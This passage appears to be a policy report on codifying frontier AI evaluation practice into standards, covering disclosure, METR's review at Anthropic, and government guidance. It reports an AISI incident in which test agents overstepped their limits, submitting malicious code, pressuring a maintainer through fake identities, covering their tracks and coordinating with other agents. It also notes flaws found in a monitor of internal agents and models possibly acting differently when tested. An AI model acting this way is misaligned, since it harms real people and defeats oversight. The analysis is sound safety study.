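The reviewers found it "highly concerning" that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its chemical and biological claims about Mythos 5.1. They pointed to SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic risk report as an example to follow. Anthropic did let outsiders test the model for some other risks, and METR's findings on automated AI research agreed with Anthropic's.

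An attestation can help the public decide whether to trust a result. It helps a standards committee much less, because the committee would learn that the elicitation was sound but not how the evaluators did it. To learn that, the committee would need its own access, or members who had carried out such checks.

Reed and colleagues note that several developers share many details of their evaluations with government safety institutes, and cite the US institute's test of OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024. The institutes publish some of what they find. AISI's public account of Mythos Preview included most of the test settings an outside reader would want, such as the number of attempts and the token limit.

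AISI is less open about its risk modelling. The British government won't say which models AISI is testing, so outsiders cannot work out what share of its results AISI publishes.

CAISI's published assessment of GLM-5.2 is easier to check, because another team can download the same model and compare results.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, follow it and publish it prominently on their websites. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues add that the duty extends to models a company uses only internally, and that breaking its own framework can cost a company up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

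The law also requires these developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

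A summary need not include prompts, token budgets or failed runs, so a developer could comply by publishing a report that would score badly on STREAM. Linking the fine to the company's own framework may encourage vague promises, because they are harder to break. The rule on explaining redactions is more promising for anyone studying what is missing, because companies that follow it carefully will give outsiders a reason for at least some of the gaps.

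Companies that sign the European Code of Practice must supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so its staff may see details that a member of JTC 21 cannot.

### Why details are missing

Know-how may be missing from published documents because it is tacit, secret, dangerous or unsettled, but companies often don't say which reason applies. Reed and colleagues could only guess that developers left out elicitation details because the details were commercially valuable or could help attackers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies report less about risks than about capabilities because they fear lawsuits.

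Where companies have given reasons, these vary:

- **Security or competition.** Anthropic and Google cited security for not disclosing some of the items in the transparency index. In November 2026 Anthropic redacted evidence from a METR assessment, saying it could speed up other developers.
- **Unsettled methods.** Microsoft explains in its framework that it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible at a time of "nascent and evolving understanding". Cohere left out the risk of models acting autonomously because it found the methods for studying it immature.
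- **Effort.** One company declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy to prepare a report. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses.

None of these companies said its staff could not put their methods into words. That is only weak evidence against tacit knowledge, since people often don't notice the skills they use without thinking. But it suggests that many of the gaps come from decisions, which a law or a paying customer could change.

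### Is most of the know-how unpublished?

Nobody can measure the share directly, because the unpublished part can't be counted. But a newcomer could learn a lot of the work from public sources. They already have Inspect and the published experiments on elicitation. AISI's protocol for running such experiments came out in July 2025, too late to influence the three reports that Reed and colleagues scored. ExploitBench and LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, provide practice material.

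Developers have published much less about how they tested their own strongest models. Some test sets are private, such as the 33 questions on biological weapons that Anthropic used for Opus 4, and none of the three reports from 2025 described elicitation in full. A newcomer would probably learn the most about when to keep trying from the record of failed prompts and abandoned harnesses, but neither STREAM nor the transparency index has a criterion for disclosing it.

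The claim that most know-how is unpublished is therefore too strong for general methods, but much closer to the truth for the records of particular tests. Companies could release some of those records with little effort and fairly safely. An attacker would gain very little from knowing a test's token budget or what score would have changed the company's decision.

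## Case reports: what happened when outsiders checked

Anthropic has several times shown METR unpublished material so that METR could say publicly whether it agrees with the company's conclusions. The value of such a check depends on what the outsider saw and how much it had to rely on the company's word.

Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They define an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, similar to today's better outside testing. AAL-4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its auditors. In between, auditors get more access and rely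 less on the company's honesty. The assurance levels are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator can do with a model. A team that could inspect every part of a model might still reach only AAL-1 if the company chose which records it saw.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster Anthropic is improving its models than it used to, and how much of the change comes from AI doing part of the research. A company whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each new model.

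According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic could refuse individual requests but still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask for or get a chance to try the unreleased models, so it checked Anthropic's analysis but not its elicitation. If Anthropic's staff had tested a model badly, METR would have relied on the resulting low score.

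The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated the ratio of how fast that score has risen since October 2025 to how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio of 2 means a year now brings as much progress as two years did before.

| Analysis | Recent rate divided by earlier rate |
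|---|---|
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. So a competent analyst with the same numbers could have reported almost no acceleration, or nearly a tripling.

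METR gives two possible explanations of the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. If the rate has doubled and AI explains 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, though a researcher who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still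 wait just as long for a training run. METR gave the estimate very little weight.

Inside access seems to have changed the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the newest internal models makes that reading hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9. Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the estimate probably didn't just reflect what the team already believed.

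METR's interviews, long stay and use of confidential data put this work above AAL-1. It probably fits AAL-2 best and was not close to AAL-4. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through the work, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### What readers of the assessment cannot check

METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential details from helping its competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redacted items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details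 of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded that rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders can dispute only the benchmark analysis, which is public.

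The redactions are less of an obstacle for a standards committee than they look. Most of what Anthropic hid appears to concern how it trains models and how quickly that training is improving. The core of METR's method, comparing two growth rates and then varying the assumptions, is published, and a committee could describe it without seeing the redacted numbers. It would be harder to describe how METR weighed the hidden evidence. METR notes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

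Heavy redaction is not inevitable either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since a rival gains more from learning how to speed up training than from learning about the risks of another company's agents.

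### Did the company change its mind?

Anthropic's reports on the same risk give a rare chance to follow a developer's conclusion through repeated outside criticism. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said it did not think the February risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anyone trained in survey methods could have made most of the criticisms of the survey, but the last criticism required more knowledge of the subject.

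METR later updated that review to add that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. It did not review whether Anthropic had been right to leave the material out.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of 2. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public description matched the central estimate but didn't tell readers how close that estimate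 was to 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR disagreed with the company about its early warning threshold, which METR thought it plausible the models had already crossed.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR's findings may have contributed, but the timing alone can't show that, and in giving this reason Anthropic did not accept that the July models had met the threshold.

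Government tests before release are harder to follow in this way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through such tests, but we can't tell how often a developer changed its conclusion without knowing what it believed beforehand. The House of Lords exchange about Fable 5 and Mythos also leaves this unclear, because Anthropic might have fixed some of the reported weaknesses first or judged the remaining risk acceptable. A short pre-release test of one model, with access the developer arranged, is roughly AAL-1.

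A company can act on a vulnerability more easily than on a criticism of an argument, because it can reproduce the vulnerability. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The findings cover the system as it stood on or before 21 July 2026. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified the patches.

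### Institutes testing in parallel

The government institutes also compare methods through an international network. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NIST reported in November 2024 that small differences in method could affect the results.

In a later exercise on AI agents, Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led one on cybersecurity. In the first strand, the institutes tested two models as agents in nine languages. They also examined how well models judge an agent's behaviour. A mistaken judge can fail an agent that behaved safely or pass one that didn't. The institutes said that finding problems with the test methods mattered more than the scores, because agent testing was so new.

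In the cyber strand, a much larger token budget barely helped on Cybench. An institute that had run only that experiment could reasonably have written a rule that a small budget is enough, although AISI's results on its own narrow cyber tasks suggest it is not.

The AAL scale does not apply to these exercises, because the institutes were studying their own methods, not checking a developer's claims. The exercises show that several governments can run a test together without any company's secrets. However, there is no known right answer to compare the results against. If two institutes report different scores, they can look for the setting that caused the difference, but agreement between them might only mean that both stopped too early.

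### AISI's own incident

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations took unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August. Its *Incident Report* explains that the team was comparing an old simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

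In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's investigations have found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the agents had been active for up to three days by then.

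AISI names several causes:

- **Internet access.** AISI had opened it on purpose, so that agents could download tools as a real attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement soon enough.
- **Monitoring.** No system was watching the evaluation as it ran.
- **The task.** In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.
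- **Instructions.** Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or to avoid deceiving people. AISI had not thought it clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine affected runs out of 43 with Mythos 5, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol had one out of 35. These are poor estimates of how often either model would behave this way, because the samples are small and the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An evaluator who counted each run as a separate attempt would have misjudged both the statistics and the containment.

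AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. AISI resumed most of its testing that week and described the changes as a first phase. It had also planned an independent review by METR. The new controls may affect scores, so comparing results from before and after the change needs some care.

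The incident is fairly strong evidence that expert practice is still changing. Open internet access and disabled safety filters were common in frontier evaluations because both help show the most a model can do. A standard written in June 2026 from the best available practice might have recommended them. After the incident, AISI decided that its staff must actively justify internet access each time.

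It is much weaker evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit. AISI's written guidelines already recommended fitting a test's isolation to its design, and AISI used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but the staff did not apply this knowledge to this test in time. A checklist for reviewing whether each permission still made sense for the newest model could have helped, and a committee could write one.

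Experts also disagree about what the incident revealed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but differ over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. The second explanation would make any test of how a model behaves less reliable. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledged that progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and said AISI would work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards.

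### Which checks reach the public

These cases are few, and companies chose to take part in most of them. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. A developer that refuses such visits produces no case report. Anthropic appears in nearly every example here, which may reflect its willingness to let reviewers in more than how its testing compares with other companies'. This selection affects AISI's incident report less, because AISI was publishing its own failure.

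METR takes no payment from the companies, though it accepts free tokens. It warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of the team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR said of a 2025 review that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them, so that review cannot reach the upper end of the AAL scale.

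The terms of a review can matter even when the company doesn't use the powers they give it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report, so their check was at most AAL-1. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the public learned this only because the review was published, and would not have known about a vetoed review.

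Five days before that review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to their review under the older arrangement and expect different terms in future.

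## Guidance written so far on how to evaluate

When AISI was a few months old, techUK (2024), a British trade association, reported that the institute would not publish its detailed methods, to stop people using them to manipulate the tests. By the summer of 2026, AISI had released much of its testing software and helped an international group of institutes write instructions for elicitation. People who run evaluations wrote most of the existing guidance, so what they managed to write down is good evidence of how much a standards committee could codify.

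### CAISI's draft on benchmarks

On 30 January 2026 the American institute CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers to a fixed set of tasks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI drew on research at NIST and on its experience of evaluating frontier models with leading American AI organisations. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

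The draft was open for public comment for 60 days. CAISI asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were only emerging, so it was probably unsure how settled the field was. It did not plan to publish the replies, but some contributors published their own. Researchers at Princeton University offered findings on how reliable AI agents are in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) recommends that the draft address evaluation for certification, which is close to how a European regulator would use a standard.

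NIST has gone further with the statistics of scoring. NIST AI 800-3 applies generalised linear mixed models, a well-known statistical technique, to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST found that the technique often measured the uncertainty in a score more precisely than current methods do. A committee could adopt it even if no member had ever tested a frontier model. NIST AI 200-2, a draft from August 2026, is much less specific. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals, so the organisation still has to choose the tests.

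### The network's steps for elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), the group of government institutes that ran the joint testing exercises, has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 CAISI hosted members, companies and other technical organisations in San Diego, and NIST (2026) reports that a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation emerged. The network finished its first best practice document in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul held around the same time.

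The result, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on CAISI's draft and adds more on elicitation. The network wrote it for third-party evaluators who run existing tests. Suppose, for example, that an evaluator wants to measure a new model's knowledge of how to attack computer networks and has found a public benchmark of 100 questions.

1. The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test and exactly which ability it should measure. They read some of the questions, and check whether the benchmark is too easy to separate strong models and whether its answers might have been in the training data.
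2. They divide the questions into three sets that don't overlap. They might use 3 for trying things out by hand, 72 for tuning the prompt and settings, and 25 for the final score.
3. They run a few questions and read the answers. If the model misunderstands the instructions or refuses, they change the prompt, and they record what they changed, why, and what difference it made.
4. They compare early results with the scores the developer reported. A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model has set it up badly.
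5. Once the tuning is finished, they run the 25 questions they have not looked at, several times each, and report the score with its uncertainty.

For the three sets, the network suggests 2 to 5 items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It took the three-way split from AISI, whose *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* presents careful elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. NAAIMES calls tuning on the same data that produces the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. Palisade made that mistake when it developed its agents on the same InterCode-CTF tasks it scored them on. An evaluator who followed the fourth step would have caught the broken SecEval run that gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%.

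The split works less well for small tests. Keeping 20–30% of Anthropic's 33 private questions on biological weapons for the final score would set aside 7 to 10 questions, so each would move the result by at least 10 percentage points. AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, is one long task and can't be divided this way. The network notes that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of items usually matters more than the share.

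The network also addresses whether every model should get the same harness, which OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about. It recommends that evaluators always score different models' answers in the same way, but vary the prompts and settings if they want to know what each model can do at its best, because they learn little about a model's abilities from a prompt that suits it badly. This rule is sensible, and a standards committee could state it in one sentence.

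A rule for when to stop trying new prompts is harder to find. Suppose the evaluator's first prompt scores 40% on the tuning questions, the second 52% and the third 53%. The network tells the evaluator to record all three, including any they discard, but not whether to try a fourth. The small last gain might mean that the model has reached its limit, or that the evaluator needs a different kind of prompt. The Glasgow physicists faced the same choice between stopping and trying again with their sapphire crystal.

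The instructions about records are still an advance, because an evaluator who follows them will have a record of failed prompts, even if nobody publishes it. STREAM doesn't call for such a record.

The document's main limitation is its scope. The network left out tests of AI agents, trials that measure how much a model helps people, red teaming, and assessments that need expert judges, as well as how to build a test and interpret the results. Most of AISI's testing of Mythos Preview, Irregular's testing of Astra and the expert panels Anthropic used for Mythos 5.1 would fall outside this scope. For agents, the network refers evaluators to other texts, including CAISI's draft and a protocol by METR.

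### What developers and AISI have shared

Developers have written guidance together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* covers the tests developers use to check whether a model could increase risks such as weapons development or cyberattacks. These tests matter most here, and the forum's members have run more of them than almost anyone else. The forum presents its report as a view of the whole field rather than any one company's methods, so a reader can learn which practices are common but not, for example, how long OpenAI's staff keep trying before they conclude that a model has failed.

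Trade secrecy could explain this, as could the difficulty of writing one text for companies that work differently, which JTC 21 would also face. A third possible explanation comes from the Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which describes the metrology of AI safety (the science of measuring it) as "still relatively immature".

AISI's Engineering Playbook, released on 18 June 2026, explains the infrastructure around an evaluation and links to the code where AISI has made it public. Its five parts cover the testing framework, ways to isolate the model, connections to the companies that host models, the researchers' working platform, and the computing needed for large open-weight models. AISI wrote that much of this work is "rarely documented" and that every team attempting serious evaluation develops it from scratch.

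This fits the economists' view of why know-how stays unwritten. Other evaluators also use what AISI has shared. Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after trying AISI's Inspect for three months, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR has built an evaluation platform on top of Inspect. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and it comes with a companion collection of over 200 ready-made evaluations.

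Apollo and METR already had experienced staff, so their success doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. A beginner with the Playbook would probably have a working test much sooner, but would still have to interpret its results.

The Playbook also goes out of date quickly. One part covers matching a test's isolation to its risk, yet AISI's own incident happened about five weeks after the release, and AISI then changed its controls with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had called the Playbook a snapshot and promised to keep updating it. A website can be updated within weeks, but changes to a European standard have to go back through a committee.

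### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice has more legal weight than any of these texts, because providers can rely on it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and model providers, academics and civil society groups commented on the drafts. NAAIMES notes that Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Roughly, the result must not come from a fault in the test, it must hold in real-world conditions, and another team must be able to obtain it.

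The appendix also requires elicitation to be at least state of the art and to match what the relevant attackers could do. It gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, at least four times as long as AISI and Apollo Research had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Providers' reports to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

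A regulator could check the samples and the number of days fairly easily, but would find it much harder to check whether a provider's methods are "state of the art". Article 55 of the AI Act calls for protocols that reflect the state of the art, and the Code calls for elicitation that reaches it, but neither describes it. Providers have to work that out from other sources, and one with weak evaluators may sincerely believe that its methods qualify.

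### What general risk standards add and lack

Standards committees have little experience with frontier models but long experience with risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five developers' safety frameworks with international standards, including ISO 31000 on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894 on AI risk and ISO 14971 on medical devices.

The standards are stronger on what a test result means. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In aviation, the accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and rarely how likely harm then becomes. A general risk standard would push OpenAI, for example, to explain what Astra's test results imply about the likelihood and severity of real attacks.

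That explanation would be mostly guesswork today. AI evaluators have nothing comparable to aviation's decades of accident records, so copying aviation's numerical limits would give a false impression of precision. OpenAI could still write down its reasoning, and outsiders could then dispute it.

Another useful rule allows a maker of medical devices to reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically evaluating how the differences could lead to hazards. Anthropic and Meta also compare a new model with others to decide how much testing it needs, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether they examine the differences as carefully. The same rule applies to the evaluators' own safety. A standard that required a new assessment of the differences between models might have prevented AISI's incident, and following it would not have required unwritten knowledge.

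General standards offer much less guidance on running the test. ISO 31000 doesn't prescribe techniques for analysing risk. Other standards describe some, such as fault tree analysis, which traces a failure back to its possible causes, but researchers have barely explored whether these suit frontier AI. General standards also rarely provide for outside testing, or for the quick first checks that some developers use to decide whether a model needs a fuller evaluation. ISO reviews its standards only every five years.

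The general standards are strongest on comparing a result with a threshold and deciding what to do, which the network left out. They offer little on elicitation and scoring, where the network's guidance is strongest. A committee could combine the two, but it would still lack a good way to estimate the probability of harm from a score.

### Which choices the guidance settles

The network's document and the Code are the easiest of these texts to compare because both contain instructions for evaluators. In the table, "value" means the text gives a number, "procedure" means it gives steps to follow, and "judgement" means evaluators must decide for themselves.

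| Choice | Network document | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Judgement: use one to justify the benchmark | Procedure: write scenarios for each systemic risk |
| Task choice | Procedure: survey benchmarks, then check difficulty, quality and possible leaks into training data | Judgement |
| Dividing the tasks | Value: 2–5 items to explore, 70–80% to tune, 20–30% for the final score | Judgement |
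| Harness | Left to other texts, because tests of agents are out of scope | Judgement, but it must match what relevant attackers could use |
| Compute budget | Judgement: suit the model's reasoning effort to the objective and report it | Judgement: it must be adequate |
| Number of attempts | Procedure: run several per item and weigh the number against cost | Judgement |
| Stopping rule | Judgement | Judgement, with 20 business days as an example of enough time |
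| Scoring | Procedure: use the same criteria for all models and check AI judges against human ones | Judgement |
| Expert baseline | Judgement: consider one, and make sure it is statistically sound | Judgement |
| Reporting | Procedure: keep logs, settings and discarded variants, and state the uncertainty | Value: at least five random samples per evaluation |

The other texts would change this assessment only a little. The Playbook and Inspect supply working code for the harness, which is better than a description of it. NIST AI 800-3 adds detail on scoring.

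Evaluators have written much more about avoiding mistakes, such as tuning on the final questions, trusting an unchecked AI judge or losing the settings, than about how hard to try to elicit a model's capabilities. The compute budget, the harness and the stopping rule had the largest effects in the experiments on elicitation, and neither text gives a number for any of them. The two invented teams that disagreed about a two-hour safety threshold could both have followed the network's advice and still reached opposite conclusions.

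### Why the gaps are there

Some of these gaps have a simple cause, separate from the four reasons know-how stays out of documents. The right value depends on the purpose of the test. A criminal with a stolen credit card can afford fewer tokens than a government, so no general document could set one budget for both. A standard for a particular threat could set a number once somebody had decided which attacker to plan for, and that is mostly a policy decision.

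Of the four reasons, unsettled methods fit the pattern best. The network began with the tests that new evaluators are likely to run first, and AISI expects its next guidance to concentrate on agents. The network also admits that it doesn't know whether cheaper versions of an evaluation are good practice, or what evaluators should do first when resources are short. Some of the gaps are closing quickly. On 24 November 2026, four months after the network left out trials of how much AI helps people, the American institute published a draft on that subject, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence. CAISI has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

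Tacit skill would leave gaps in slightly different places, mainly where an evaluator reads a failed run and decides what to try next. The guidance has a gap there too. The network tells evaluators to read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into categories, but not how to distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that only needs a better prompt. AISI and CAISI both have experienced staff and wanted to help newcomers, yet neither produced such a rule, which suggests that this judgement is hard to write down. However, if AISI succeeds in developing its check for whether a token budget is large enough, that would show that part of the judgement was unsettled rather than tacit.

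Commercial secrecy probably explains the vagueness of the industry's joint reports better than it explains the gaps in the institutes' guidance. The institutes don't sell models, yet they gave no number for the budget and no stopping rule. But developers tell them some things in confidence, which they may have felt unable to publish.

The danger of helping attackers explains a narrower set of omissions. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, but would withhold test data on chemical, biological and cyber threats and details of how to bypass safeguards. That would explain why examples and threat models are missing, but not why the number of attempts is, since that number is of almost no use to an attacker.

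Governments may also have written guidance that they have not published. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents. Those documents may not contain test methods, but if they do, the US government has already written down some of the know-how that seems uncodified to observers in Brussels.

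### Routes into formal standards

Both governments have started to turn their evaluators' guidance into material for standards. NIST is writing "zero drafts", which it makes as thorough as it can before a committee starts work. It plans to submit one on AI testing to INCITS/AI, an American standards committee led by the private sector. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* reports that the first zero draft was about documenting datasets and models, with comments open until 16 September 2026. NIST therefore began with reporting, which people have found to be one of the easiest parts of evaluation to write down.

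AISI's plan of 12 October 2026 follows the British prime minister's promise at the United Nations to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI names the practices it considers most urgent and invites developers to help work them out, together with partners such as CAISSI, but it doesn't ask for power to impose them. The plan is to write guidance, so it doesn't yet settle any of the choices in the table.

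With either route, a committee would not have to start from nothing or from one developer's policy, but it would also inherit the gaps in existing guidance. If JTC 21 wrote its standard from today's guidance, it could tell evaluators how to divide their questions, check their scoring and keep their records. It would still have to invent a stopping rule, or find some other way to make sure evaluators had tried hard enough.

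## What a standard could require without containing the methods

A committee that cannot write a good stopping rule could instead prescribe the steps evaluators follow, the details they report or the skill they must demonstrate. Or it could leave the testing to a body that keeps its tasks secret. EU law narrows these options, because anyone may read a harmonised standard and courts must be able to interpret it.

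### Two rulings on harmonised standards

In 2005 the Irish builder James Elliott Construction used under-floor stone so poor that the building above it cracked. The repairs cost €1.6 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-613/14, James Elliott Construction*. The builder sued Irish Asphalt, which had quarried and supplied the stone. A European standard covered such stone, so the Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's highest court what legal weight the standard had.

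In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it. The Court reached this conclusion even though a private body writes the standard and companies can prove compliance in other ways. Its reasons were that the standard's provisions determine whether a product is presumed to conform, and that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the standard's development. The Court can therefore interpret harmonised standards, which Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, regards as an extension of the Court's jurisdiction.

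The Court also said that, under the construction law of the time, EU countries could not impose extra requirements on stone that met the standard. But Irish courts hearing a contract dispute were not bound by the standard on how the stone could be proved bad, and they did not have to presume that compliant stone was fit for its purpose. If the same reasoning applied to AI models, a single country would find it hard to tighten a weak testing standard, but a customer suing a developer could still present results from better tests in court.

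In March 2024 the Court opened harmonised standards to the public. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for copies of some of them. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, including intellectual property, according to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024). The Court found that the public interest in disclosure outweighed these interests. The reform the Commission proposed in October 2026 would write free access into law and set up repositories for the standards, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

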